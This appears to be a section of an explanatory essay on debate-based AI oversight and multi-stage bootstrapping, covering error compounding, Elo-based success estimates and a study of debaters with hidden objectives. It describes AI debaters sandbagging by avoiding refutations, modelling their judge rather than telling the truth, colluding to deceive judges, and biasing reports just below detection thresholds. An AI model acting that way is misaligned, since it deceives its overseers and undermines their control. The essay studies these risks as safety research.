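The staff rely on M2's opponent to check its arguments, and they check some of M1's verdicts by hand. They have to trust that M1 judges these debates as well as it did in its own tests, even though the debaters are now stronger and have an incentive to find its weaknesses. They must also trust that M2 isn't hacking its own exploration by deliberately avoiding good refutations, which would leave M1 with none to judge.

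Now suppose M1 accepts a faulty shortcut for handling missing data, and the staff make the same mistake. In debates about affected reports, the copy that defends the shortcut wins, so training teaches M2 to defend it, whether or not M2 can tell that it's faulty. Rechecking doesn't catch the error, and when M2 becomes the judge, it rewards M3 for the same mistake.

A few wrong verdicts could also teach M2 a more general strategy, which is to work out what its judge believes. Barnes told Filan that mistakes in the training data favour a model that reasons about the training process over one that tries to describe the world honestly. The first model can predict the verdict even when it is wrong, while the honest one loses reward in those cases.

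Whether errors build up depends on how many each stage corrects. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each new judge gets 2% of the topics wrong that its predecessor got right. If no stage corrects inherited errors, the judge will be wrong on 1 − 0.98^10 of the topics after ten stages, or about 18%. If each stage corrects half of the errors it inherits, the error rate stays below 4%.

Debate could provide some of these corrections, because a debater that detects the flaw in the shortcut can win by convincing M1 of it. But a debater will stop making that argument if it never persuades M1. Staff could also bring in outside statisticians periodically, or test the models on reports where later evidence has shown which conclusion was right. Smaller steps alone would not correct the shared mistake about missing data.

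Replacing M1 with M2 also assumes that M2 will be honest in a new role. M2 learned to be honest as a debater because its opponent would win by exposing a lie. When M2 is the judge, nobody is rewarded for exposing a bad verdict. The company could have two models debate whether M2's verdict was right, but that debate would need another judge.

Even so, bootstrapping avoids the circularity critics describe. Each stage needs a judge that can recognise the truth when slightly stronger debaters argue about it, rather than an honest model already as strong as the one in training. The method still assumes that the first judge has this ability and that each later judge retains it, including when the model changes role from debater to judge.

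Researchers can test the assumption about the first judge today, because that judge is a person. Barnes said that if people don't slightly favour the truth even when the debaters are evenly matched, "it seems like we're kind of screwed overall". Irving and colleagues infer from their PSPACE theorem that there may be a threshold of judging ability above which only the debaters' own capacity limits debate. Whether people are above this threshold is an open question. If they aren't, Irving and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote of several judges, giving more weight to better ones or training people to judge.

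The steps are harder to test because developers can compare two models' scores on a set of problems but have no similar measure of how far a model's aims have moved. However, debate might only need to work until AI systems trained this way could help people find a better method of alignment.

### Success over several stages

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* tries to quantify this kind of plan. The researchers measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. For debate, they used 13 models, with ratings from 1103 for the small Llama 3.2 3B to 1377 for GPT-4o. Two debaters took opposite sides of a question for three rounds, and another model judged. The researchers used 20 questions from each of four datasets.

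The researchers used the results to give each model one Elo rating as a judge and another as a debater. A judge has a 50% chance of reaching the correct verdict when its rating equals the debaters' rating, and a ten in eleven chance when its rating is 400 points higher. The debater rating measures how hard it is to judge a model's debates correctly, so it can be used to measure the gap between judge and debaters, but it can't show whether an honest debater could beat a stronger liar.

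The researchers then modelled a chain of stages, in which a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which becomes the trusted model for the next stage. The chain succeeds only if every stage does, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here pᵢ is the chance that the overseer succeeds at stage i. The researchers estimated P for a total gap of 400 Arena points between the first overseer and the final model, using the best number of stages. Three other games provide a comparison. In Mafia, a group has to find the hidden villain among its members. The other two involve finding a flaw that a model has planted in a program and stopping an AI system from escaping in a simulation.

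| Game | Estimated chance of success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Planted flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Simulated escape | 9.4% |

The estimate for debate is only 1.7 percentage points better than the 50% a judge would get by picking a side at random. Debate looks far better than the other games partly because random play almost never succeeds in them. The estimate also extrapolates beyond the data, since the largest gap between any two of the tested models was 274 points.

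The mathematics of the chain is more informative than these estimates. Suppose that every extra point of general ability adds one point to a model's rating in the game, both as overseer and as the model being overseen. Let a be the overseer's advantage in the game when both models have the same general ability. If the developer divides a total gap of D points into n equal stages, the Elo formula puts the chance of success at

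P = [1 / (1 + 10^((D/n − a)/400))]^n

For a gap of 1,000 points, the formula gives these results:

| Stages | Gap at each stage | No overseer advantage | 400-point advantage | 800-point advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.3% | 3% | 24% |
| 2 | 500 | 0.3% | 13% | 72% |
| 5 | 200 | less than 0.1% | 25% | 86% |
| 10 | 100 | less than 0.01% | 19% | 84% |
| 20 | 50 | less than 0.01% | 8% | 77% |

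Small steps help only if the game favours the overseer. If it doesn't, each stage is at best an even contest, and adding stages makes failure more likely. The researchers prove that a single stage is then the best choice, though its chance of success is still poor. With a 400-point advantage, five stages are much better than one, but twenty are worse than five, because each stage would fail one time in eleven even with no gap, and these risks add up. So Shah's plan to keep the gap small works only if each stage is also reliable.

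The chain also can't be more reliable than its first stage, because P is never larger than p₁. This matters especially for debate, where the debaters' ratings barely rose with their general ability. Starting with weaker debaters would make the first judge's work only slightly easier, so extra stages can add little to the overall chance of success. Under this model, a developer would gain more by finding a better first judge.

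However, the model describes training poorly because it treats a stage as one game, whereas a real stage of debate training would use thousands of verdicts. If the true side wins 60% of debates on every kind of question, honesty is the better strategy, even though 40% of the verdicts are wrong. The chance that a stage produces a dishonest model could therefore be much lower than the chance that any one verdict is wrong.

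However, the percentages can't be used to forecast whether bootstrapping will work. The formula assumes that stages fail independently, but the missing-data example shows how one stage's error can cause the next. The researchers acknowledge that dependencies between stages could make errors either compound or shrink. They also assumed that the debaters would really oppose each other, although advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge.

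### Honest answers and other aims

Even if every stage produces a debater that successfully defends true answers, that debater may have other aims. Holland and colleagues give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe, in which the debater also wants the judge to believe that neglected maintenance caused the damage. It can choose evidence that proves the bridge unsafe and subtly points to poor maintenance. The judge reaches the correct verdict, but the debater has also influenced the judge's view of what caused the damage, which was not under debate.

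Their mathematical example uses the protocol in which debater A reports a probability for each step of a program's run. Let Q be +1 if the hidden claim is true and −1 if it is false. A honestly estimates each probability, then adds a small amount Δ times Q. All its reports are therefore slightly too high if the claim is true and slightly too low if it is false.

Debater B also estimates each probability from samples, so it allows for small differences between its estimates and A's reports. If Δ is below 1/(2400K), where K is again the program's sensitivity to small changes, A's chance of winning stays within about 1.4 percentage points of the program's chance of accepting the input. If K is 1, A could shift each report by up to 0.04 percentage points.

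One shift of that size reveals almost nothing, but the shifts are all in the same direction, so over T steps their total grows in proportion to ΔT, while random variation grows only as √T. The hint becomes noticeable when Δ√T is around 1, which for a shift of 1/2400 takes about six million steps. Holland and colleagues prove that the information A reveals grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, until the judge has learned a substantial part of what it could learn about Q.

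As a partial remedy, they also propose letting B challenge A's average error over a window of W recent steps, where random errors tend to cancel out but a constant bias doesn't. In their theorem, a debater whose shift is at least 1/(150K√W) then wins at most one debate in 150, while one that reports without bias still wins at least 60% of debates when the answer it defends is correct. A window of 256 steps is enough to catch a shift of 1/(2400K). The judge has to do more work, and a smaller shift can still go undetected, but if A halves the shift, it needs four times as many steps to convey the same hint.

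Holland and colleagues did not train any models. Their results show that winning honestly need not remove a hidden objective, but not that debate would give a model one. A model that acquired such an objective before debate training could keep it and still pass every test of whether its answers were true. In a bootstrapping plan, the company would then make that model a judge, and it could favour debaters that served the same objective whenever the evidence was close.
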